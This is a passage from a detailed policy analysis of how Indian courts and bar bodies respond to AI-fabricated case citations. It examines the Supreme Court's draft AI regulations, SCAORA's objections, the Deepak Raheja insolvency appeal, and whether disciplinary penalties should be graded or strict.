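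The BCI would still have to define an authoritative source. A published law report or a court's website should qualify, but a second chatbot should not. Cost need not be a serious objection for Supreme Court cases, since the Court's official reports are free to search online. An advocate in a small town who relies on High Court rulings may have more trouble, so a fair rule would let her cite a certified copy or a printed report.

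England's Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its AI advice in November 2025 after High Court rulings on fabricated judgments. According to Legal Cheek's *Barristers given fresh AI guidance amid rise in fake cases cited* (2025), barristers should understand how a system such as Gemini, Perplexity, Harvey or Microsoft Copilot works before relying on it to prepare a case. The Bar Council also warns about hallucinations, biased training data and weak cybersecurity. Barristers remain entirely responsible for accuracy and confidentiality.

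Advocates would do well to understand the tool, but that would be a poor disciplinary standard. A committee would struggle to decide how much an advocate understood about a commercial product whose workings the developer keeps secret, but it could decide fairly easily whether she opened the judgment. The statement about responsibility would be worth borrowing because it addresses the excuse that the software, a junior or the client was to blame.

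Narrow guidance is also possible. In March 2026 the State Bar of California's ethics committee issued the *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations*, which covers only hallucinations. The July direction is about as narrow, so the BCI could comply without first taking a position on AI and confidentiality or fees.

### Disclosure and checks before filing

In November, the Chief Justice instead suggested rules on disclosing any "material" use of AI. In the same speech, he urged lawyers and students to verify AI output against primary legal sources and warned against relying only on AI detectors to prove misconduct. He seems to have been thinking mainly of law schools.

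Disclosure would help judges decide which filings to examine closely, but it does not establish that a cited case exists. It also gives careless advocates a reason to stay silent. If detectors are unreliable, as the Chief Justice suggested, courts would have little means of catching them. Advocates and judges would also argue over the word "material", because the BCI allows advocates to use AI for polishing language and summarising documents, and it is hard to say when such help becomes material. A duty to check every authority, whatever its source, avoids these problems and also covers a non-existent case copied from an old brief.

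A duty to check citations is hard to enforce without evidence that the advocate checked them. One option is a short certificate with each filing, in which the advocate states that she has read every authority cited. Advocates can fall into signing such certificates without reading them, but the certificates would still considerably change a disciplinary case. An advocate who cites an invented case may only have been careless, but if she also certified that she read it, she made a false statement to the court about her own conduct, which is much harder to defend as an honest mistake.

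Requiring advocates to attach a copy of the page they rely on would probably work better, because they can't attach a page without finding it. In the Bombay case about the flat, such a rule would have spared the judge and his law clerks a fruitless search. It would not stop someone from forging the page, but forgery is much more serious than negligence.

The proposal on Law and Other Things for software that searches every electronic filing would take the burden off both sides. The software would need a complete collection of judgments to check against, which is close to what the judges in *Gummadi* meant by a sovereign database. Until courts have one, a failed search would sometimes mean only that the collection lacked a genuine High Court ruling. When a search fails, the software should therefore trigger a question to the advocate, and a person should review the answer before anyone makes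 an accusation.

A rule also needs to say who must check the authorities when several lawyers work on a filing. Under Formal Opinion 512, managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI and supervisors should see that colleagues follow them. That fits a law firm better than the common Indian arrangement in which an advocate elsewhere prepares a compilation and an advocate-on-record in Delhi files it. For that arrangement, the BCI could require whoever signs the compilation or the filing to check the authorities personally or get written confirmation from a named colleague who has. A disciplinary committee would then know whom to ask if a false case turned up.

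### Which rules bind and which only advise

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory. It interprets model rules, which bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them |
| Bar Council of England and Wales, November 2025 guidance | Advisory. The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers under a separate code |
| State Bar of California, March 2026 advisory | Advisory, though it comes from a committee of the body that regulates lawyers there |
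| BCI, June 2026 answer to Parliament | Does not bind disciplinary committees |
| BCI, July 2026 circular | Directs State Bar Councils to act; applies advocates' existing duties to social media |
| Chief Justice's November 2026 suggestion | A proposal in a speech |

The foreign documents have no force in India. Even in their own countries, they matter mainly because lawyers there also have binding duties. The English code, for instance, forbids barristers to mislead a court "knowingly or recklessly". In June 2025 the English High Court, ruling on the Qatari banking claim that the Andhra Pradesh High Court later discussed, said that guidance alone was not enough and that the profession's leaders had to ensure lawyers followed it.

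The BCI could act most quickly by issuing a circular like the one of 17 July, restating the duty of honesty and explaining that it includes reading what one cites. It would not need the Chief Justice's approval as long as the circular created no new standard of conduct. But an accused advocate could still argue that her carelessness was not misconduct under the older rulings.

A formal rule under Section 49 of the Act would be stronger. The Chief Justice has been complaining about false citations since February and seems unlikely to refuse his approval. The rule could not overturn a Supreme Court decision, but it could help disciplinary committees distinguish tolerable from culpable negligence. If the BCI borrowed the English term "recklessly" and stated that it covers citing an authority without opening it, committees would have a standard to apply and advocates would know it in advance.

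## The Supreme Court's own draft rules on AI in courts

The Supreme Court's own rules could also bind advocates on AI. On 3 June 2026, a month before the July judgment, the Court's AI Committee published its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026. The draft would require lawyers to tell a court whenever they had used AI to prepare a filing. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reports that Justice P.S. Narasimha heads the committee. He also sat on the benches in *Gummadi* and the July case. When he and Justice Aradhe told the BCI to write a norm for advocates, his committee already had a draft norm out for comment.

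### Kerala's policy and the white paper

The Kerala High Court issued India's first court policy on AI on 19 July 2025. According to Dhanam Online's *No AI in judgments*, it applies to district judges, judicial officers, court staff, interns and law clerks, a list that does not include advocates. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that judges may never use AI to reach a finding or a judgment. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) mentions penalties for violations.

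Kerala's courts must also log every use of AI, including which tool they used and how someone checked its output (Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025)). Such a log would have helped in the July case, where nobody established who had found the six false authorities or which tool they had used.

On 5 December 2025 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the lower house of Parliament that there was no formal policy for adopting AI in judicial processes, Lokmat Times reported. He presumably meant a national policy, since Kerala's was over four months old. The Supreme Court's research centre had published proposals the month before in *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Mehta and Nayak (2026), two lawyers at the firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, list its main recommendations in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*: ethics committees, secure in-house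 tools instead of public chatbots, disclosure, audit trails, and independent verification of all AI output. They regard the draft regulations as the white paper's proposals with legal force added.

Bhaskar and colleagues expressly excluded the wider legal profession from the white paper's scope, but its last chapter includes about a page of "suggestive guidelines" for lawyers. Law and Other Things wrote that the paper does not cover lawyers, which is not quite right and probably reflects the stated scope. The draft regulations would replace the suggestions with duties for lawyers.

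### Which courts, and from when

The regulations would apply to the Supreme Court, the High Courts, all lower courts, and every tribunal or statutory commission that decides cases, including the NCLT and the NCLAT. They probably would not cover officials like the tax officer in *KMG Wires*, who made an assessment and was not sitting as a tribunal.

The Chief Justice of India would choose the date the draft rules take effect in the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice of each of the 25 High Courts would choose it for that court and those beneath it. Mehta and Nayak contrast Kerala, which has made an AI transcription tool compulsory for witness evidence in its district courts, with Gujarat, whose High Court is much warier. The two High Courts could easily choose different dates, and an advocate who appears in several states would have to keep track of them.

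The date the draft rules take effect at the NCLT in Mumbai would apparently depend on the Bombay High Court, but the Supreme Court's AI Committee would supervise the Mumbai bench because it is part of a national tribunal.

Mehta and Nayak call the draft binding, but the regulations do not cite the constitutional or statutory power behind them. This could matter in a contested case, where an advocate punished under the regulations would surely ask which power the court had used. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules about its own practice and the people who practise before it, but only with the President's approval. High Courts make their rules under other provisions.

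### What courts could use AI for

A court could use an AI tool only with written approval from a new Apex Body at the Supreme Court or from the AI Committee of the High Court concerned. The approved purposes include transcription, translation, scheduling, legal research, summaries and chatbots that explain procedure to litigants. They also include "citation verification", so a court could run software that looks up every case an advocate cites.

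The draft forbids courts to:

- decide a case by algorithm alone;
- score people for bail, flight risk or credibility as witnesses;
- predict how a party, witness or lawyer will behave;
- use an unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty;
- monitor judges, advocates or litigants, unless a law specifically authorises it.

A Chief Justice could relax other parts of the regulations for a particular court or tool, but not these prohibitions.

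Courts would have to take "reasonable care" to verify AI output before using it, but a proviso in Regulation 8 would let the officer responsible for the tool skip verification by recording reasons in writing. On paper, a tribunal member could lawfully have skipped the check that would have prevented the July case. The committee wrote the proviso a month before the Supreme Court held that even an iota of fabricated precedent undoes a decision. The committee should now remove it, at least for precedents, because a judge who relied on it would risk having the whole decision set aside.

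### What lawyers would have to do

Choudhury, in *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, describes the bargain as permission to prepare pleadings and evidence with AI in return for telling the court. The details are mostly in Regulation 43 of the draft published by the Supreme Court of India:

- A party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit any document, pleading or evidence must declare this on a set form at the time of filing.
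- The court may then ask which system the person used, how much it contributed and what the person did to verify the output.
- Anyone who uses synthetic data, meaning AI-generated material that imitates real data, must disclose that as well.
- If a filing turns out to be fabricated, false, misleading or inaccurate because AI generated it, the person who submitted it bears "full responsibility" and cannot blame the tool.

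The draft requires lawyers to declare any use of AI, whereas courts must tell the parties about an AI tool when it "materially assists" in handling their case (though a later clause requires a form for any use that the court itself initiates). The draft's definition of AI excludes general-purpose software unless it has AI built in, as word processors and legal databases increasingly do. On a literal reading, an advocate who accepts a suggested rewording from her word processor would have to file a declaration. Judges will learn nothing from these declarations if nearly every filing carries one.

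If a filing is false, the court "may pass such orders as it deems fit against the responsible person". These orders presumably include costs, rejection of the document and referral to a State Bar Council. They cannot include suspension from practice, because of the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling on contempt. The draft states no consequence for failing to declare AI use in an otherwise accurate filing, so an advocate risks little by not declaring it.

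The draft rules improve on the July judgment in two ways. They make whoever submits a document responsible for it, so an advocate-on-record who files a colleague's compilation could not argue that the colleague "cited" the cases. They also cover litigants who argue their own cases, as the company director Mohammed Yasin did in Bombay, and who are outside the Bar Councils' disciplinary power.

The definition of generative AI in Regulation 3 also bars anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified "through a designated centralised mechanism". Regulation 44 provides for an AI Content Verification Authority to manage the verification standards and tools. Neither provision makes clear whether this authority would check that cited cases exist or only whether AI wrote the text.

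Checking every AI-assisted filing centrally would be an enormous job in a country with roughly 49 million pending cases. According to The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026), the government has earmarked Rs 53.57 crore for AI, blockchain and similar technology in the courts, or about 11 rupees per pending case. An automatic search for each citation might be affordable, but human review of each document would not be. The same report raises doubts about whether AI is feasible in district courts that lack adequate infrastructure.

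### The advocates' association objects

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) asked the Court to drop the declaration and the court's power to demand details. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported the submission on 18 July. According to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, the association argued that the Advocates Act and the Supreme Court's rules already make advocates personally responsible for the accuracy of their filings. It also said routine disclosure would be impractical and could prejudice litigants or influence the judge.

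Instead of disclosure, SCAORA proposed that advocates certify that they have personally verified every citation, precedent and statutory authority. This statement would go in the certificate that already accompanies a petition for special leave to appeal.

The argument from existing duties is weak, because if those duties make a disclosure form unnecessary, they make SCAORA's own certificate unnecessary too. The worry about prejudice is more convincing. After the Chief Justice criticized AI drafting in February, an advocate might reasonably fear that judges would read a filing less generously if it disclosed AI use, even if every case in it was real.

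The Court's own white paper shows how ordinary undeclared AI use has become. Several links in its footnotes carry the tag that ChatGPT adds to addresses it supplies, so someone probably used it to find sources. The acknowledgements thank several people but don't mention ChatGPT. Finding a government press release this way is fine as long as someone then opens it, but an advocate who did the same for a written submission would have to declare it under Regulation 43.

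SCAORA's certificate would cover petitions for special leave, which only the Supreme Court hears, but not the written submissions and compilations that lawyers file later in a case. It would also not apply in the High Courts, district courts and tribunals, where most of the known false precedents first appeared. The committee could fix this by requiring the certificate with any filing that cites authority, in any court.

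### Seats for practising advocates

SCAORA also complained that the draft largely excludes practising advocates from the bodies that would run the system. It asked that its president or a nominee have a permanent seat on the Apex Body, and that practising advocates sit on the AI Committees, the Judicial Committee and the committee that manages case data.

Under the draft, the Apex Body would have six judges and at least one advocate with expertise in technology law or a related field. The Chief Justice of India would choose that advocate, so the bar would have no representative of its own. The AI Committees, which would approve tools and could add local directions, would consist of judges and members of their secretariat. SCAORA is right that this leaves out people who would have to follow the rules every day.

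A seat for SCAORA would only partly solve the problem, because its members file cases in the Supreme Court, while the hardest questions about cost and internet access will come from district courts. The draft also gives no seat to the BCI or any State Bar Council. An advocate with a trial practice would probably add more than a second specialist from Delhi.

### The case for disclosure

Rohit Kumar Singh (2026), in *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human*, an opinion article in The Pioneer, argues that openness makes responsible use normal: "Secret use of AI creates risk; disclosed and verified use creates trust." He would require disclosure only where a lawyer has used AI "materially", a narrower duty than the draft's. (He also writes that lawyers caused the July problem by using AI without verification, which the Supreme Court did not find.)

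A declaration can help the other side decide what to check. In *Greenopolis* the opposing lawyers found the false precedents by looking them up, and a busy advocate is more likely to look up citations after a warning. Disclosure can also reveal uses of AI that a citation check would miss. A client may want to know that her lawyer has put her papers into a public chatbot, and a judge needs to know if software translated a witness's statement or altered a photograph.

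The draft's main mistake is to treat evidence and legal argument alike. Disclosure suits evidence such as a photograph, because there is often no public original to compare it with, so the court has to know how it was made. How an advocate found a precedent hardly matters, since anyone can look up the judgment to see whether it exists, so verification suits citations better.

Singh asks for both duties. No lawyer, litigant or court officer could rely on an AI-generated case or quotation without checking it against an authentic source, and every citation found with AI would need a record of its case number, court, date and source. He would treat the excuse "AI gave it to me" as professional negligence.

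The power to ask questions after filing is also worth keeping, though SCAORA wants it removed. A judge who can't find a cited case would naturally ask where it came from. Courts can already do this, as the Andhra Pradesh High Court did with the Vijayawada trial judge, but an express power would make evasion harder. The final text should protect an advocate's prompts, because they may contain a client's instructions or strategy.

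### Which duty would have caught the six authorities

If the bank's affidavit is right and the tribunal found the six false authorities itself, no duty on lawyers would have prevented their use. Neither the bank nor the company would have had anything to declare about them, and an advocate could honestly have signed SCAORA's certificate.

A duty on the tribunal to disclose that it had used AI for research might have helped indirectly, by giving Pooja Ramesh Singh's lawyers a reason to look up the authorities when they first appealed. They might still not have done so, and the order would already have removed the company's directors.

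The tribunal would have caught all six before issuing the order only if it had read the quoted paragraphs, because two of the citations were correct. The draft's "reasonable care" standard leaves unclear whether a judge must read the quoted paragraphs or only check the citations.

The false authorities may instead have come from a party's written submissions, which the affidavit does not plainly rule out. If so, a certificate from the advocate would have been the best protection, provided it covered quotations. SCAORA's wording, as Bar and Bench reports it, refers to citations, precedents and statutory authorities. Adding "and every passage quoted from them" would make clear that quotations are covered. A declaration that the advocate had used AI would have warned the tribunal but left it to find the errors.

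### What happened after 15 July

The regulations are still in draft. Comments closed on 15 July 2026, and on 24 November the Hindi newspaper Jagran still called them draft rules in an article on how AI is changing India's courts. Searches on 6 December found no final text, no revised version and no notification bringing any part of the draft into force, so it is unclear whether the committee has accepted any of SCAORA's objections.

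A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University sent the committee general comments, each with a recommendation (Mishra, Narain and colleagues, in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Mehta and Nayak object that, under the draft, only the courts could audit their own AI tools, and litigants harmed by a prohibited use would have no timetable for a remedy. They also want binding minimum standards for training. Alternative Law Forum cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, while only 9% of judicial officers had received any training or information about AI. The case of the Vijayawada judge, who was using an AI tool for the first time, shows why training matters.

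The delay is acceptable if the committee uses it to align the draft rules with the July judgment. Meanwhile, advocates have no declaration to sign and no BCI norm to follow.

### If the BCI also made rules

The regulations and a BCI rule could both apply to the same false citation. The judge could reject the filing and order costs under the regulations, while a State Bar Council could decide whether the advocate should keep her licence. Her declaration to the court would be useful evidence in the disciplinary case, particularly if she had denied using AI.

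The draft came out on 3 June, and the BCI's answer to Parliament became public the next day. So far, the committee has wanted lawyers to disclose their use of AI, while the BCI has wanted them to check the AI's output against an authoritative source. An advocate can do both. The duties would conflict only if, for example, the BCI told advocates not to reveal details that a court could demand under Regulation 43.

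The draft does not mention the BCI or the Advocates Act, but under Regulation 54, another law on the subject prevails where the regulations are inconsistent with it. A formal BCI rule under Section 49 of the Act would probably count as law for this purpose, but a BCI circular probably would not. The regulations would override administrative instructions wherever the regulations gave someone more protection. This is another reason for the BCI to make a formal rule.

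The BCI also has a reason not to wait for the Court's draft regulations. They would reach advocates one High Court at a time, and a Chief Justice could relax the disclosure duty or delay its start. A BCI rule could apply to every advocate in India from the day it took effect.

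## Action against advocates since July 2026

In October 2026, in *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, the Supreme Court criticised an advocate-on-record over a filing full of allegedly invented precedents but penalised no one. It is one of two firmly documented cases from the months after the July judgment. In the other, the false precedents came from a customs authority.

| Court and date | Who supplied the material | Who was held responsible | Sanction | Referral to a Bar Council | Outcome |
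|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, reported 2 September 2026 | A customs authority | The authority | None reported against any official | None reported | Court set aside a Rs 425 crore penalty |
| Supreme Court, 15 October 2026 (*Deepak Raheja*) | The appellants' side | Advocate-on-record criticised; costs proposed against the appellants | None, after the first appellant's death | None reported | Court heard the appeals and dismissed them |

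The table probably omits some cases. The searches on 6 December did not thoroughly cover the High Courts and tribunals, where most of the known pre-July false precedents first appeared.

The Supreme Court of India's July judgment, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), opens with the complaint that a tribunal had "yet again" relied on hallucinated material. Two months later, the Court dealt with a customs authority that had also relied on such material. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) quotes the Court's view that AI may serve as "training wheels" but that giving it "the pilot's seat" would be imprudent and dangerous. As with the Bombay tax assessment in *KMG Wires*, the Court could cancel the decision, but no Bar Council can discipline the official who made it.

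The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions on AI hallucinations around the world. Its May 2026 version predates the July judgment, so it can't be used to count Indian decisions since then. Even an updated version would count court decisions rather than disciplined advocates, and it would omit false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with orally.

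### The hotel loans behind *Deepak Raheja*

The case began in December 2017, when Piramal Finance agreed to lend Rs 500 crore to Gstaad Hotels, which owns the JW Marriott in Bengaluru, and Rs 100 crore to Neo Capricorn Plaza, which owns the Crowne Plaza in Pune. The hotels' takings went into a controlled account. Each day, 66% of the money went to running costs and 34% to a retention account for servicing the debt.

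Five years later Piramal and a related lender transferred the loans to Omkara Assets Reconstruction, a company that takes over debts and recovers them. In February 2023 Omkara demanded Rs 666.53 crore from Gstaad, giving it three days to pay, and Rs 119.99 crore from Neo. It then asked the NCLT to put both companies into insolvency. The tribunal did so in January 2024 and again in July 2025, after further litigation in the NCLAT. The NCLAT upheld the second pair of orders that August. *Deepak Raheja vs Omkara Assets Reconstruction Private Ltd* (Justices Datta and Masih, 2026) sets out this history.

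Deepak Raheja, Gstaad's promoter (roughly, its controlling owner), appealed to the Supreme Court with one other person. He had argued before the NCLAT that Gstaad was not in default in November 2022. According to LatestLaws, he said withdrawals from the retention account had distorted the calculation, and that the lender should have counted reserve money it had never paid out.

This position was difficult to defend. The unpaid reserve was Rs 3 crore, a tiny fraction of Omkara's claim. Gstaad had also sued in Karnataka to undo the transfer of the loans, and the High Court there recorded Gstaad's submission that it had not disputed that payments were overdue. An advocate with such a case has few genuine authorities to cite, and may be less inclined to question a list of helpful ones.

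### More than a hundred citations

On 27 November 2025, senior advocate Neeraj Kishan Kaul, representing Omkara, told Justices Dipankar Datta and Augustine George Masih that Raheja's rejoinder (his reply to Omkara's answer) cited more than 100 nonexistent judgments. The Law Reporters' *India SC to Probe claim of AI-created Citations in Major Insolvency Dispute* (2025) reported the allegation two days later.

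LatestLaws reports that Kaul also claimed the rejoinder misquoted facts, cited the same ruling for different legal propositions, and relied on decisions that had never dealt with the point. Some of the citations were reportedly criminal rulings presented as insolvency precedents. Advocates misdescribed real cases long before AI, sometimes through haste or wishful reading, but a hundred non-existent cases in one document are much harder to explain that way.

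The judges said they would "take the appellant to task" if the allegation proved true, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court to examine claim that imaginary AI-generated case laws were cited*. They directed the warning at Raheja rather than the advocate who had filed the document. They also decided to examine the citations separately from the insolvency appeal, which would continue on its merits.

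The case was due back on 8 December. Senior advocate C.A. Sundaram, for Raheja, did not contest the allegation. He apologised for the document, which somebody else had filed, and told the bench, "I have never been more embarrassed." He said he agreed completely with Kaul and called the filing a terrible error.

He then read out an affidavit from the advocate-on-record, who apologised unconditionally, promised to be more careful and asked to withdraw the rejoinder. The judges replied, "We cannot simply brush it aside." But they asked why the advocate-on-record should take the blame when, according to the document, the litigant had guided its drafting. caalley's *Fake cases, twisted verdicts as petitioner files 'AI reply'* (2025), a repost of a Times of India report, has the fullest account of this hearing.

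That statement is weak evidence of who used the AI tool. Indian affidavits routinely include a line that counsel drafted the document on the client's instructions, and the wording here may have been only that standard line. But Raheja or his staff may in fact have written the rejoinder. A promoter facing the loss of a luxury hotel has a strong reason to get involved in the drafting, and an advocate-on-record may find it awkward to rewrite a paying client's text, though he can still decline to file it.

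Kaul wanted the Court to refuse to hear Raheja, but the judges heard the appeal. Kaul had argued that a bench with 70 to 80 cases to hear could not be expected to spot false authorities, and that the real issue was fabrication, regardless of the tool used.

### Two accounts of the advocate-on-record

The judges discussed the false citations at the end of their 50-page judgment of 15 October 2026, calling the episode "an undesirable incident". The appellants had placed a compilation of judgments on record, and Omkara had immediately objected that it was "replete with AI generated non-existent judgments". The judges wrote that when they asked about the compilation, the advocate-on-record tried to put the entire responsibility on his clients. Thyagarajan reports that the judges thought he was feigning ignorance of its contents. Senior counsel later accepted responsibility and asked for forgiveness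 on the appellants' behalf.

This is hard to reconcile with the December report, in which the advocate-on-record apologised unconditionally and it was the judges who suggested that the client was to blame. The advocate-on-record may have blamed his clients when first questioned and apologised by affidavit afterwards, since the judges wrote that senior counsel's apology came after the attempt to shift blame. The judges may also have meant their December question sceptically, asking why the advocate's own document pointed to the client if he was now accepting the blame.

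The accounts also differ on what the document was. The press described a rejoinder in 2025, while the judges referred to a compilation. They may have meant the same filing, but the difference could matter in a disciplinary case because a rejoinder can just list citations, whereas a compilation normally contains copies of the judgments. If this one did, somebody had produced text for rulings that no court gave, and an advocate who even skimmed it would have had a good chance of noticing.

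### No costs and no reported referral

Justices Datta and Masih first intended to make the appellants pay exemplary costs, which are set to punish rather than to reimburse the other side. They explained that they had replaced the order for payment with "no order as to costs" because they had since learned that Raheja had died.

Raheja's death only partly explains the result. Sparing his estate is understandable, but he had a co-appellant, and the judges could have ordered costs against the advocate-on-record personally. They criticised the advocate more sharply than anyone else, yet he would have paid nothing even under their original plan.

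The judges did not identify the allegedly false decisions or separately find that AI had generated any particular one. They had less need to, because Raheja's own counsel had conceded the error. But the judgment is of limited use to other courts as a precedent on hallucinations, because the judges criticised an advocate without finding exactly what he had filed.

Thyagarajan does not mention the judges making a referral to a State Bar Council or citing the July judgment. A short news report could easily leave out one citation among many, so the omission of the July judgment proves little. The omission of a referral is better evidence that the judges did not make one, because it would have been the most newsworthy part of the story.

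They had plenty of grounds. Pretending not to know what is in one's own filing is dishonest, and an advocate who does it can't rely on the older rulings that protect honest mistakes. The filing predates the July judgment by at least seven months, which might have made the judges reluctant to apply that judgment's misconduct holding to him, but misleading a court had long been misconduct when he filed.

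The judges dismissed both appeals on the merits, so both hotel companies stayed in insolvency. They held that the NCLT need not work out exactly how much a company owes before admitting an insolvency application, which disposed of much of the argument about the retention account.

The October judgment also bears on the July rule that even "an iota" of fabricated material undoes a decision. The disputed compilation was on the record of the appeal, so the October judgment would itself be open to challenge if a decision failed whenever such material reached the judges. Justices Datta and Masih evidently saw no difficulty in deciding the case after the other side had exposed the problem. That supports the narrower reading, under which a decision fails only if the judge relied on the false material, but only modestly, because the judges are not reported to have discussed the point.

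### State Bar Councils

The searches on 6 December found no decision by a State Bar Council or the BCI's disciplinary committee against an advocate for citing a fabricated precedent, but they were too limited to rule one out. A state council's reprimand could easily go unreported, so confirming that there are none would require checking the councils' own records.

It is also early to expect decisions, because a State Bar Council has a year to finish a disciplinary case. A complaint made the day after the July judgment could properly remain undecided until July 2027. If the councils have still published nothing by then, the lack of published decisions will be considerably more significant.

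The advocate-on-record in *Deepak Raheja* could still face proceedings. His State Bar Council could open a case on its own initiative after reading the Supreme Court's criticism. Omkara could also complain, though it has won its case and would gain nothing from his punishment.

The Supreme Court did not identify which authorities were false or put each one to the advocate, so the council would have to do both. At about a minute per search, checking a hundred citations would take less than two hours. His affidavit of apology would be strong evidence that he filed them. His state of mind would be harder to prove, because the judges' remark about feigned ignorance was a passing observation in somebody else's appeal. He would be entitled to dispute it, and the December report would help him.

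### Why judges seldom refer advocates

*Greenopolis*, the homebuyers' case in Delhi, ended when the petition was withdrawn. On 13 February, Justices Nagarathna and Bhuyan dismissed another petition with a warning. *Deepak Raheja* ended with an apology and harsh words from the court. All three cases involved advocates, but none is known to have led to a referral.

Costs orders have the same attraction, because a judge can make one in the same judgment without deciding who typed what into a chatbot. The party answers for its own side's filings. The weakness is that the party may have done nothing wrong. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire* describes courts "cracking down on lawyers" and mentions costs imposed by the Bombay High Court. If that refers to the January order for Rs 50,000, Mohammed Yasin, a company director without a lawyer, had filed the submissions.

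Costs are also a weak deterrent in large commercial cases. A sum of Rs 50,000 matters to an individual, but it would be negligible beside a demand for Rs 666 crore. An order against the advocate personally would have more effect, and it would not have lapsed with the client's death. But the judge would first have to hear the advocate, which takes time, and it may put the advocate in conflict with the client in the middle of the case.

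A quick apology is worth rewarding because it saves the other side the expense of proving each citation false and lets the court get on with the appeal. But Raheja's side apologised only after Omkara had checked the citations and told the judges. An apology at that stage shows that the advocate accepts he has been caught. An advocate who apologises before anybody else notices deserves much more credit, because he could have kept quiet.

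Judges may also become more lenient later. In March, two other Supreme Court judges removed the Bombay High Court's criticism of Yasin, while telling parties to be careful (Bakshi, 2026, *Menace Of Citing AI-Generated Fake Judgments Rampant Not Just In India*). An advocate who follows these cases would reasonably conclude that the most likely result of a false citation is brief embarrassment in court.

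Referral is the only ordinary route to a penalty on an advocate's licence. It is slow, takes the matter away from the judge, and may end a career, so a judge who thinks the advocate was merely foolish will hesitate. Judges also hesitate because the BCI has failed to publish any norm, so they cannot tell whether a council would respond with a reprimand or a year's suspension.

That hesitation rests partly on the idea that a referral is itself a punishment. In an Australian case in Charlotin's database, the judge described a referral as non-punitive and in the public interest. A lawyer had given the court a list of authorities and summaries that came from an AI research module in his office software, and nobody at his firm had checked them. The judge accepted his unconditional apology and gave him credit for being candid, but still referred him to the legal regulator in Victoria. In September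 2025 the regulator barred him from acting as a principal lawyer, meaning one who is responsible for running a practice.

Justices Datta and Masih could similarly have accepted the apology, heard the appeals, and sent the compilation and the affidavit to the State Bar Council without comment. They would not have needed to make a finding on each citation, because the council must decide for itself whether there is a case to answer.

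Kaul's proposal that the Court refuse to hear the appellants was the worst of the available options. It would have punished the clients for a document their advocate was responsible for filing. It would also have left open the question about the NCLT's duties, which other companies in insolvency needed answered.

### Graded or strict penalties

The July judges wanted strictness, and the best argument for it is that checking a citation is easy and offenders are rarely caught. An overworked judge and an opponent who can't afford a database subscription may well both miss a false case. When most offenders escape, the few who are caught have to face serious penalties, or advocates will have good reason to risk skipping the check. Strictness also treats a famous senior advocate and an unknown one from a district court alike, which a discretionary system may not.

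There is a practical argument too. A fixed penalty would spare disciplinary committees a long inquiry into what the advocate believed.

False citations vary widely in seriousness. One advocate copies a single invented paragraph from a real judgment that he has looked up. Another cites more than a hundred non-existent cases in a filing and then claims not to know what it contained. A penalty heavy enough for the second would be far too harsh for the first, and the Act doesn't let the BCI fix a penalty.

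Strict penalties may also reduce enforcement. Judges already avoid referrals when the consequences are uncertain, and they would probably avoid them more if every referral led to suspension. Automatic suspension would also give advocates more reason to blame their clients and less reason to admit anything. The advocate in *Deepak Raheja* reportedly tried to blame his clients even when the immediate threat was an order for costs.

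Graded penalties have a weakness too, since they can end in no penalty at all. Every advocate has an explanation, most are sorry, and a sympathetic committee can always find a reason to be lenient. Law and Other Things calls India's response "scattered" and "reactive", and discretion without published guidance is a large part of the reason.

The better arrangement is to make referral routine and let the penalty vary. A judge who finds that an advocate has cited a non-existent case would first ask for an explanation, which would filter out typing errors. Unless the explanation resolved the matter, the judge would always send the papers to the State Bar Council, without implying any view of the advocate's guilt. The council would set the penalty according to how many authorities were false, what the advocate did to check them, and how soon she told the truth about them. An advocate who expected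 a referral every time would have a stronger reason to check her citations than one who faced a severe penalty that judges rarely triggered.

The Act gives enough discretion for this, though less than Victoria has. An Indian disciplinary committee has no express power to restrict an advocate to supervised practice, an option that would suit a careless beginner, but it can make a suspension as short as it likes. On the judges' account of *Deepak Raheja*, suspension would be justified, mostly because of what the advocate-on-record did after Omkara objected.

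Routine referral would give State Bar Councils more work, but these cases are simple by the standards of professional discipline. The main evidence is a document the advocate filed, and a clerk with access to the law reports can check its citations in an afternoon.
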